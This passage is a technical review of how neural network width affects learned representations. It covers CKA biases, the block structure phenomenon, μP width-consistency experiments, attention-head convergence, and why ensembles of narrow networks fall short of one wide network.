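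In small networks, similarity varied from layer to layer in a checkerboard pattern. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations, a pattern called the block structure. It lay mostly in the last two of the network's three stages and appeared in every seed of the large networks compared, although its size and position varied between seeds. Networks without shortcut connections also had it.

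Representations inside the block structure differed sharply between random seeds, while those in layers outside it were fairly similar. Wide and deep networks without a block structure also had similar representations, and a layer in one matched the layer at the same proportional depth in the other.

The cause becomes clear when CKA is written in terms of principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction in which its activations vary most across inputs. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For two layers X and Y,

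$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance along component i of layer X, and $u_X^i$ lists each input's position along that component, scaled to length 1. The squared dot product $\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$ is 1 if two components order and space the inputs identically, and 0 if they are unrelated.

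Suppose each layer has one component with 90% of the variance and another with 10%. If the layers share only the large component, their CKA is 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99. If they share only the small one, it is 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.01. So a component with nine times the variance counts 81 times as much. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirmed this by changing one principal component of a dataset at a time. The effect on CKA closely followed the square of that component's variance.

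In networks with a block structure, the first principal component explained most of the variance inside the block and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. In networks without one, it explained much less. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first principal component from each layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared.

The layers inside the block also contributed little to the task. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy rose steadily through the layers of networks without a block but barely improved inside a block. They then deleted one group of layers at a time, leaving the shortcuts in place. Deletions from the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly in networks with a block structure, but more in networks without one.

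Whether the block appears depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same networks on smaller samples of CIFAR-10, the block appeared in narrower networks that had not shown it on the full dataset.

### A few images produce the block

A follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced the dominant component to a small group of images. Most test images lay close together along this component, but a few lay orders of magnitude further out than the median. These few shared a simple visual property, which changed with the seed. In one 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, while in the same design trained from another seed they had white ones.

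To check that the background colour was responsible, the researchers filled an entire image with the colour of its top-left pixel. A solid blue image activated the first network's layers more strongly than the original photographs did, while a solid white one did not. The pattern was reversed in the other network.

The researchers then left out the 10% of test images that lay furthest along the component and recomputed CKA. The block vanished in all three of the 164-layer networks they checked, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The large differences between seeds inside the block therefore mostly reflect how each network responds to a minority of images. CKA is especially sensitive to such outliers. Klabunde and colleagues review work in which moving the representation of a single input far enough reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero,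 without making the classes any harder to separate.

The block appeared early in training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), its pattern changed little after epoch 20, but the set of outlying images associated with it kept changing until much later.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the block without reducing accuracy by penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose slightly. Randomly altering the colours of training images weakened the block, as did starting from a network trained on another dataset. The penalty and pretraining also made networks with different seeds more alike.

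These results show that the block arises when large networks train in a standard way on small datasets, and that width does not always produce it. The researchers caution that language models, which train on much larger and more varied data, need separate study.

### Why the two findings can both hold

Excess capacity alone cannot explain why Morcos and colleagues found that wide networks trained from different seeds converge on similar representations. Both they and Nguyen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, and the widest networks in the Morcos study had 3,584 channels in their last layers. The standard ResNet design that Nguyen and colleagues scaled up has only 640 at ten times its normal width. If networks that are large for their data always diverged across seeds, Morcos and colleagues should have seen similarity fall at the largest widths, but they report no such reversal.

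The studies looked at different layers. Morcos and colleagues compared only the final convolutional layer, so they would have missed a long block of similar layers that ended earlier in the network. Their networks were also fairly shallow, which left less room for such a block.

The choice of measure may matter even more. As an invented example, suppose that two networks trained from different seeds share ten components, each with 1% of the variance. The remaining 90% in each network lies in a single component that is unrelated to the other network's. The shared components contribute 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 to the numerator of CKA, and the denominator is 0.9² + 0.001 = 0.811, so the CKA is about 0.001.

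Weighted CCA gives each component a weight roughly proportional to the square root of its variance, provided all components are spread similarly over the units. The dominant component, with 90% of the variance, then has a weight of √0.9 ≈ 0.95, and the ten shared components, with 1% each, have a combined weight of 10 × √0.01 = 1, so the similarity is 1 / 1.95 ≈ 0.51. A dominant component that differs between seeds can therefore make two layers look entirely different under CKA but moderately similar under weighted CCA.

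Both studies also trained their networks under conditions that differ from those the theory assumes. Neither used μP scaling, and in the runs that Vyas and colleagues matched under μP, feature kernels did converge as width grew. The theory also assumes that every network sees the same sequence of batches. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between blocks to both the initial weights and the batches each network received.

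No experiment has yet varied the layer, the measure and the parameterization in the same set of networks, so their relative importance is unknown. The evidence suggests that wide networks share most of their structure outside the block, while the dominant component inside it can be specific to each run.

### Similar loss with different representations

Two networks can perform equally well with different representations, even without a block structure. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models, including standard classifiers and many language models, that compute each logit as the dot product of the input's final representation and a vector for the label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear transformation,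 provided that the representations and the label vectors span all the available dimensions.

The researchers proved that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only close. A model can represent the images of each class as a cluster near the vector for their label. A second model can have the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the label vectors moved to match. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident in the same labels, so their probabilities converge while the arrangements stay different.

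In a simulation of this construction, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 or less.

Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. Two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs' predictions also differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows that networks with similar loss can have different representations, but not that networks with similar predictions can.

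In a synthetic task, researchers trained networks to classify points on a plane by their angle, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256. They kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy. As width increased, the output probabilities and representations became more similar across seeds, and similarity varied less between pairs of networks. The final representation had two dimensions in every network, so a larger layer could not have raised the similarity score by itself.

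### Scores that rise with width alone

In most other comparisons, the layer under study does grow, and this can raise CKA without any real similarity. Take two layers of width N whose activations are random and unrelated, and compare them on P inputs. With finitely many inputs, a unit in one layer will by chance correlate slightly with a unit in the other. For units with a variance of 1, each squared covariance averages about 1/P. There are N² pairs of units, so the squared covariances add up to about N²/P. The same sum for one layer compared with itself is about N + N²/P. CKA divides the first sum by the second:

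$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{N^2/P}{N+N^2/P}=\frac{N}{N+P}$$

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers would score about:

| Width N | CKA by chance |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

Units in real layers are correlated, so the effective width is smaller and the inflation is usually less extreme. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also proves that inflation affects layers that share a signal. In the paper's model, if half of each unit's variance comes from a signal common to both layers, the true CKA is 0.25, but the CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as width grows.

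One remedy is a corrected formula. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a version that removes the bias and can fall below zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a more general method that works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one layer, so that its activations for one input are paired with the other layer's activations for a different input, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
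3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 when the threshold is 0.50. In tests on vision transformers from the same families, with the number of inputs fixed at 1,024, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

This problem does not undermine most of the results on width. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator, so inflation did not create the block structure. Morcos and colleagues compared 128 channels at every width, and the representations in Nielsen and colleagues' synthetic task always had two dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, so inflation may account for part of their finding that wider networks learn more similar representations.

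The correction matters more for claims about large released models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a common representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* retested this with language models and vision models of many sizes, on 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, it reports how strongly similarity to the vision models rises with the capability of the language model:

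| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotating one layer onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The correction also accounts for the usual practice of reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, which gives deeper models higher scores because they have more pairs to choose from. This may be why the correction changes the unbiased CKA as well. After the correction, every pair of models was still more similar than chance, but the trend with capability was weaker.

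Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's ten closest neighbours that are the same in both representations. By chance it is about 10 / 1,023, or 1%, at any width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain that this measure tests a weaker form of agreement than CKA. Two models can agree on which inputs are close together without agreeing on the distances between all of them. The models in this comparison also differ in depth and training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of width.

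### What a similarity score says about a network's function

A low score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks computing exactly the same function can have a linear CKA close to zero, simply because they duplicate different units. Suppose that two layers contain the same two unrelated features of equal strength. The first layer has m copies of one feature and a single copy of the other, and the second layer has the reverse. The next layer can compensate by shrinking the weights on the copies, so both networks give the same answers. The CKA between the layers is

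$$\frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

which is about 0.2 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Wide layers have more room for such copies, although the proof does not show that training produces them in these proportions.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether popular similarity measures track differences in how networks behave. A good measure should, for example, change when someone deletes important directions from a layer and reflect differences in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while the Procrustes measure did well on most tests. A later benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues describe compared more than 20 measures with differences in accuracy and predictions, and no measure was consistently best.

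## Networks of different widths trained on the same stream of data

Most networks in the similarity studies were trained under standard scaling, and changing the seed often changed the data order too. Vyas and colleagues instead trained networks of many widths under μP, showed them all the same examples in the same order, and compared them throughout training. If infinite-width theory describes real networks, all networks beyond some width should have the same loss, give each input the same logits and form the same feature kernels.

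The researchers call a quantity consistent if, beyond some width, its values very probably all lie within a small interval. They looked for two signs of this. As width increases, the difference between one width and the next should shrink, and the networks should get steadily closer to the widest one.

### Tasks, networks and training

Most of the runs were online, meaning each network saw each example once. Large language models train in much the same way. A network that never sees an example twice can't improve its score by memorising it.

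| Task | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 18 layers | One pass, gradient descent with momentum, batches of 250 |
| ImageNet | ResNet with 18 layers | 1,048,576 images, several passes, Adam |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Transformer with 4 layers | One pass, Adam, batches of 32 |
| C4, text from the web | GPT-2-style transformer, 125 million parameters at the starting size | 2.5 billion tokens |

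The ImageNet runs repeated their images, but heavy random changes to each image on every pass kept training close to online. The transformers trained on Wikitext-103 learned to fill in hidden words. The CIFAR-5m networks used layer normalization, which rescales each input separately, instead of batch normalization, which rescales activations using the whole batch. Each network therefore computes the same function in training and testing.

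A scaling rule specifies only how settings change with width, so two rules can give the same settings at one chosen width. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) attributes this to a free constant in each rule. Vyas and colleagues chose 64 channels as the starting width of their ImageNet networks and used μP to determine the settings for every other width.

### Where the loss curves meet

On CIFAR-5m, networks with 128 or more channels had nearly identical losses for the entire pass through the data. On ImageNet, the loss curves nearly agreed over four passes at a width of about 512. The Wikitext-103 transformers needed a width of about 4,000 to nearly agree over a single pass. On C4, all the curves agreed early and separated later, and wider networks agreed for longer. Where the curves separated, the narrower networks had the higher loss.

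All of these widths are within the range that engineers use. But they are not directly comparable, because a channel in a convolutional network holds a whole map of the image, while a unit in a transformer holds one number per token.

The two image tasks allow a better comparison because both used an 18-layer ResNet. Four passes over the ImageNet sample total about 4.2 million images, slightly fewer than the five million in CIFAR-5m, so the number of images does not explain why ImageNet required four times the width. ImageNet's thousand classes and more varied photographs are a more likely cause, although the two tasks also used different optimizers.

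### Agreement on individual inputs

Networks with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also tracked the correct answer's logit on one held-out input for each task. On all three tasks, the curves for the widest networks lay close together, and the narrower a network was, the further its curve lay from them.

Over a larger sample, the root-mean-square logit gap between each network and the widest one shrank regularly with width on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and Wikitext-103. The gap between successive widths shrank too. Transformers trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam showed the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence that widening a network under μP eventually stops changing its individual predictions.

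Part of the gap might come from the random function each network computes before training. To test this on ImageNet, the researchers repeated the comparison with networks whose outputs started at zero. The gaps between networks of width 128 or 256 and a network of width 512 were nearly identical to those in the original runs. The networks still started from different hidden weights, so the test rules out only the initial output as a source of the gap.

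Vyas and colleagues did not report how often two widths chose different labels, and the logit gap is only an average over inputs. Suppose that two networks differ by 0.1 on 990 images and by 2 on the other ten. The root-mean-square gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{990\times 0.1^2+10\times 2^2}{1000}}\approx 0.22$$

which is also the value for two networks that differ by 0.22 on every image. A small gap therefore limits how many predictions can differ greatly, but it does not exclude a few large changes.

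### Why harder tasks and longer training need more width

Small differences in learning speed build up over training. In the earlier example, where the error at infinite width decayed as exp(−t), a network of width N had exp(10t/N) times as much error left at time t. To keep this ratio below 1.1, the width must satisfy

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{10\,t}{\ln 1.1}\;\approx\;105\,t$$

Staying close to the limit until t = 5 therefore requires a width of about 525, and until t = 20 about 2,100. Doubling the width doubles the time for which a network stays close. Wider networks also agreed for longer in the C4 runs.

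The drift affects the loss only while there is still error to remove. In the same example, the absolute gap at width 128 is about 0.030 at t = 1 but 0.003 at t = 5, because by then both networks have learned this part of the task. If a task consists mostly of parts that a network learns quickly, the gaps open and close early. A hard task has many parts that take much longer, so some are still being learned whenever training stops. This would explain why a width of 128 was enough for CIFAR-5m but not for ImageNet.

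The example assumes a fixed learning speed for each part of the task, but a real network's kernel changes as it trains. In the general version that Vyas and colleagues derive, the 1/N correction to the kernel accumulates throughout training.

### Activations, feature kernels and attention

Theory also predicts that the units of a wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. Vyas and colleagues tested this with eight seeds of the CIFAR-5m ResNet by examining the values in the final block before the nonlinearity. These values were normally distributed before training but not after, so the features had changed. Their distribution after training had nearly the same shape at every width.

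The feature kernels also converged as width increased. When averaged over seeds, kernels from networks of different widths matched even in fine detail in every block, and their CKA with the widest network's kernel moved towards 1. Width alone can inflate CKA, but unrelated layers would not share such a detailed pattern. The averaging is a more serious limitation because it removes differences between seeds. The result therefore shows that the average kernel converges, but it is weaker evidence that any two individual networks have similar kernels.

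Networks of different widths still agreed after some repetition of the data. ResNets trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs reached about 95% accuracy. Their final-layer kernels had little structure at initialization, and training led to similar kernels at all widths.

In the Wikitext-103 transformers, the distribution of activations stayed close to a bell curve, though training changed its mean and variance. The kernels of the feedforward blocks and the attention matrices, which show how strongly each token draws on every other token, moved towards those of the widest network. This held for passages of both 35 and 128 tokens.

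The agreement between attention matrices has a side effect in these transformers, which were widened by making each head larger. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) prove that under training by gradient descent, all the heads in a layer become identical as their size goes to infinity, so a layer with many heads computes only what a single head could.

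Under μP, attention heads become identical as their width n grows. To score a pair of tokens, a head computes a vector with n entries for each token, takes the dot product of the two vectors and divides it by n. At initialization the terms of the dot product are random, so their sum is only about √n in size, and after the division it goes to zero as n grows. This random part is the only source of differences between heads. Training correlates the entries of the two vectors, which adds a part of order n that does not vanish after the division and is the same in every head.

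In vision transformers with 16 heads trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5m, the variance of attention across heads fell steadily as the size n of each head increased. The variance did not fall when the researchers divided the key-query products by √n, as ordinary transformers do, but they prove that this scaling has no stable limit under gradient descent as n goes to infinity.

Engineers can also widen a transformer by adding attention heads of a fixed size, as they do for many language models. Bordelon and colleagues show that the heads then stay different from one another, but the logits and feature kernels still approach fixed values because the output averages over many heads. Two transformers can therefore give the same answers without having matching heads. The researchers checked the logits in small vision transformers, using the average output of the widest models as the reference.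 Early in training, the mean squared difference from the reference fell in proportion to 1/(number of heads) as heads were added, but later in training it fell more slowly with the number of heads.

### Sharpness and step-to-step fluctuations

Vyas and colleagues also compared how the networks move during training. One measure is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. When λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. For a learning rate of 0.01, that threshold is 200. In practice, sharpness tends to rise until it nears a threshold like this and then hover there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

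On CIFAR-5m with batches of 2,000 images, sharpness rose to a plateau in the same way at different widths. In a second test, with batches of only 32 images and a high learning rate of 0.3, the loss jumped up and down from step to step. Early in training, the individual jumps lined up across widths.

Networks of different widths can have similar sharpness even when their losses and neural tangent kernels (NTKs) differ. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compared convolutional networks with a reference network of width 4,096. Over ten epochs, the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero, while the gap in loss grew faster than t^0.6, where t is training time, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew roughly as t².

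Noci and colleagues suggest that sharpness moves toward the threshold in networks of every width. If so, similar sharpness is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same function, because the learning rate largely determines sharpness. The similarity can still explain why a learning rate that suits a small network also suits a large one. Noci and colleagues found similar results for larger ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet and for GPT-2 on text. Late in training with cross-entropy loss, sharpness starts to fall again, and when this happens depends on width even under μP.

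### The same widths under other scaling rules

The agreement depends on μP. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) repeats the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of neural tangent parameterization and μP, starting from a width of 64 instead of 128. With all other settings fixed, test loss rose with width under neural tangent parameterization and fell under μP.

Vyas and colleagues ran three further controls under standard parameterization.

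- ResNets on CIFAR-5m trained with a high learning rate. Their losses oscillated differently at each width from the start, and later spiked at different times. Some widths converged at a given learning rate while others did not.
- On Wikitext-103, the researchers discarded the widest transformers, which had failed to train at the shared learning rate. Even then, the logit gap to the widest remaining network did not shrink steadily with width.
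- Fully connected networks learned a quadratic function. Under μP, their loss curves matched down to the fluctuations from step to step. Under standard parameterization, narrow networks learned features faster than wide ones.

These controls show that increasing width is not enough to make networks agree. They do not show that networks in everyday use disagree, because each control set the learning rate without adjusting for width, and engineers normally retune it. Retuning would probably not close a logit gap like the one Vyas and colleagues measured, because Haas and colleagues showed that the logits of such networks grow with width, but the predicted labels could still agree.

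### What a finite reference network can show

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network of this kind, so every gap above is a distance to another finite network. This can make the true distance look smaller or larger. Suppose the average logit at width N differs from its limit by b/N. Against a reference of width 4,096, a network of width 2,048 appears to be off by

$$\frac{b}{2048}-\frac{b}{4096}=\frac{b}{4096}$$

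which is half its true distance. Random differences between seeds have the opposite effect, because the variances of the two networks add up. If the whole gap came from seeds, the same comparison would overstate the distance by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22.

Comparing successive widths helps. If each doubling of the width multiplies the gap by the same factor r, and the last measured gap is d, then the widest network lies at most

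$$d\,(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=\frac{d\,r}{1-r}$$

from the limit. For r = 0.5 this is d, and for r = 0.9 it is 9d. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the gaps keep shrinking at the same rate. Vyas and colleagues point out that shrinking gaps alone do not guarantee a limit, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever although its terms shrink. They rely on the shape of the loss curves across widths to argue that a limit exists.

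Behaviour can also change at widths beyond the largest one a study tests. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained two-layer networks under μP on a synthetic task. The best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the rate that had been best for smaller networks was clearly worse for larger ones. Experiments at smaller widths alone would not have revealed this shift.

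The test samples were also small. The ImageNet gaps come from 1,024 images, about one per class, and the Wikitext-103 gaps come from 100 hidden words. A kind of word that makes up 1% of the text has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 random words. The samples are large enough to show the average trend, but not whether rare inputs behave differently.

The evidence is most limited for language models. The transformers whose logits were measured had only four layers and were trained for one pass through a fairly small text dataset. Training on C4 is closer to how companies train language models, but limited computing resources kept the researchers from measuring much beyond loss curves there.

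Every comparison held training time fixed. When developers increase width and data together, the extra training moves a network away from the infinite-width limit while the extra width moves it closer, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

### How far later work has carried the result

Researchers have since extended μP to much larger models. They have mostly tested whether the best training settings carry over from small models to large ones, and less often whether the models agree on individual predictions. The best settings can carry over even when the models don't agree. In the experiments by Noci and colleagues, one learning rate was best at every width, but the losses at different widths grew further apart.

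The closest follow-up in language modelling is again by Bordelon and colleagues, who trained small transformers on C4 with Adam. After 10,000 steps, models with many heads and models with large heads had extremely similar feature kernels. Their losses were still around 5, so they typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 150. In theory, agreement should be best at this early stage of learning.

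Ghosh and colleagues studied Llama-style transformers of different widths. They split the reduction in loss at each training step into the part from the few directions in each weight matrix that lowered the loss most and the part from all remaining directions. The first part was nearly the same at every width and accounted for most of the improvement. The second part grew with width, mainly late in training, and mattered most for hard examples. This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' finding that networks of different widths agree early in training, after which wide networks gain a growing advantage.

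The split was less clear under Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each weight separately. The improvement was spread over many more directions, and less of it was in the part that stays the same across widths. The evidence that networks of different widths agree under Adam and plain gradient descent may therefore not fully apply to Muon, which developers have used to train language models with around a trillion parameters.

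Training settings carry over between model sizes under Muon and similar optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that μP gave nearly the best settings for language models of every size tested, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the right scaling, these optimizers trained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but this advantage quickly disappeared when the scaling was wrong.

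*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Their theory shows that the training dynamics approach a fixed limit as width, depth and the number of experts grow, provided the share of active experts stays the same. In their tests, good learning rates and initial weight scales transferred between models of 51 million and 2 billion parameters. These results support a common limit, but the tests compared average losses and did not check predictions on individual tokens.

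Zheng and colleagues report that other extensions cover diffusion transformers, which generate images, and state-space models, which process text without attention. But according to *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025), the usual mathematical framework for infinite-width limits cannot describe some of these designs, including the state-space model Mamba.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) trained fully connected networks on a series of tasks and measured how much they forgot of the earlier ones. Wider networks forgot less when feature learning was weak but more when it was strong. In both cases, as width increased, the amount of forgetting approached that of a simulated infinite-width network.

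Released language models offer a looser test at larger sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines over 1,400 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The probabilities the models gave to words went through the same phases during training, first following word frequency, then the patterns of increasingly long word sequences. These statistics, together with how closely a word's meaning fits its context, explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour. That would make models of different sizes look alike even if they did not approach a common limit.

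*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models spread their attention over the tokens of 850 documents. Average agreement was 0.89 between models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data. It was 0.82 between Pythia models of equal size that differed only in their seed, but that comparison used longer documents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Models in one family usually differ in depth as well as width, and their developers did not necessarily use μP.

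## Why narrow networks fall behind wide ones later in training

Narrow networks fall behind wide ones later in training, and averaging the outputs of several narrow networks closes only part of the gap. Averaging removes the variance due to random seeds but not the bias due to narrow width. The relative size of this variance and bias determines whether several narrow networks can replace one wide network.

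### Seed variance and the bias of narrow width

Take one input with correct output y. Let $f_s$ be the output of a narrow network trained from seed s, $\bar f$ the average of $f_s$ over all seeds, and $f_\infty$ the output of an infinitely wide network. With squared error, the average gap between the narrow networks and the wide one splits exactly into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_s(f_s-y)^2-(f_\infty-y)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s(f_s-\bar f)^2}_{\text{seed variance}}+\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2-(f_\infty-y)^2}_{\text{bias of narrow width}}$$

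Suppose the correct output is 1, four narrow networks give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a very wide network gives 0.9. The narrow networks' squared errors average 0.135, and the wide network's is 0.01, so the gap is 0.125. The average of the narrow outputs is 0.65, which has a squared error of 0.1225. Averaging the outputs therefore removes 0.0125, a tenth of the gap, and the remaining 0.1125 is bias.

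An ensemble of E networks still has 1/E of a single network's seed variance, because independent deviations partly cancel. The bias can be negative on a single input if the narrow networks are closer to the right answer than the wide one, but it is usually positive over a whole test set.

Vyas and colleagues apply the same split to classifiers and language models trained with cross-entropy. They average the networks' logits and count the resulting drop in loss as variance. The remaining gap between the ensemble and an infinitely wide network is the bias of narrow width. In statistics, by contrast, "bias" usually means the average predictor's whole error, including error that even an infinitely wide network would make.

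### Ensembles of narrow networks against one wide network

Vyas and colleagues trained ensembles at several widths on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and Wikitext-103. The members of an ensemble saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. On ImageNet, adding members beyond the third hardly changed the loss, so small ensembles were enough to estimate the bias.

At large widths, neither extra width nor ensembling reduced the loss much. Ensembling helped at smaller widths, but the bias was much larger than the variance. A single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones on all three tasks, and the bias was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

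The comparison also depends on the number of weights. Four networks of width N have about as many hidden weights as one network of width 2N. Let b be the bias and v the variance at width N, and suppose both fall as 1/N. The four-network ensemble then has a gap of b + v/4, and the network of width 2N has a gap of b/2 + v/2. The ensemble has the smaller gap only if v is more than twice b, but Vyas and colleagues found that bias was the larger part of the gap.

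Bordelon and Pehlevan measured how much more slowly their narrow CIFAR-10 ensembles learned by fitting each ensemble's training loss with C·exp(−R·t), where t is training time and R is the ensemble's learning speed. After they rescaled time by R, the training curves for different widths matched. In that experiment, the narrow ensembles followed the same path as the wide ones, but more slowly. Slower learning alone would not explain a network that stops improving altogether.

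### How the gap shrinks with width

To see how quickly extra width pays off, Vyas and colleagues fitted the training loss at each width N with

$$\text{Loss}(N)=C\,N^{-\beta}+D$$

Here D estimates the loss of an infinitely wide network, C sets the size of the gap, and β sets how fast the gap closes. If β is 1, doubling the width halves the gap. If β is 0.5, doubling removes only 29% of it, and halving it takes four times the width.

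The curve was fitted to the ImageNet networks after two passes through the data and to the Wikitext-103 transformers after one. It accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss between widths on both tasks. The exponents were well above zero, which supports the idea that the loss approaches a limit as width increases. They differed between the tasks, and both were significantly different from 1.

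This conflicts with the 1/N prediction, which keeps only the first term of a series in 1/N. It suggests that the later terms still matter at the widths tested.

The earlier example of a network whose learning speed is off by 10/N illustrates this. At time 20, a network of width 2,048 has 1.103 times as much error left as an infinitely wide one, and the first term of the series gives 1.098. At width 128, the true ratio is 4.8, but the first term gives only 2.6. With longer training, the first term becomes inaccurate at larger widths too. The theory can therefore be correct in the limit of very large N but inaccurate for the networks people train.

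A close fit does not precisely determine the infinite-width loss D, because changes in C and β can compensate for changes in D. Suppose the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.70 to 2.50 as width doubles twice. The fitted curve has β ≈ 0.58 and D = 2.10. If the last loss were 2.52, β would be 0.74 and D would be 2.25, so a change of 0.02 in one measurement would move the estimated limit by 0.15. Fits to more than three widths are less sensitive, but extrapolating far beyond the widest network remains risky.

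### A model in which the exponent depends on the task

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) presents a simple model that produces a 1/N gap early in training and a different exponent later. The target is a sum of many components, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …. Component k contributes about $k^{-a}$ to the loss and takes about $k^{b}$ time to learn. The learner has only N random mixtures of these components, which represent the frozen features of a finite network, and it learns how to combine the mixtures.

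After time t, the learner has picked up roughly the first $t^{1/b}$ components. As long as this number is well below N, training time limits the loss, and learners of different sizes perform about equally. But N mixtures can capture only about N components, so the loss eventually levels off at the sum of the remaining ones:

$$\sum_{k>N}k^{-a}\;\approx\;N^{-(a-1)}$$

up to a constant factor. In their simulations a was 1.5 and b was 1.25, so the late gap fell as $N^{-0.5}$, although the early gap fell as 1/N. With these values, a learner of size 1,000 would level off after a time of about 1,000^1.25 ≈ 5,600, and one of size 2,000 after about 13,400. The exponent depends on the task because a describes how much of the target lies in components that are hard to reach.

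The same model explains why averaging many small learners cannot replace a larger one. In a simplified version, the target has 100 equally important components, and each learner has unlimited data but only 25 random mixtures of these components. Each learner recovers the part of the target within the 25-dimensional space its mixtures span, which is a quarter of the target on average. Averaging many learners therefore gives every component a quarter of its correct size, leaving an error of (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56.

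| Predictor | Share of the error that remains |
|---|---|
| One learner with 25 mixtures | 0.75 |
| Average of 4 such learners | 0.61 |
| Average of infinitely many | 0.56 |
| One learner with 100 mixtures | 0 |

Four learners with 25 mixtures cost as much as one with 100, but the single large learner can represent the whole target.

Bordelon and colleagues also use the model to calculate how to split a fixed budget of size times training time to get the lowest loss. For realistic values of a and b, the best training time grows as $N^{b}$, as does the time a learner of size N takes to level off. If developers increased size and training time together on this schedule, a larger model would have a smaller gap to the infinite limit, but the gap would remain a similar share of the loss that training could still remove.

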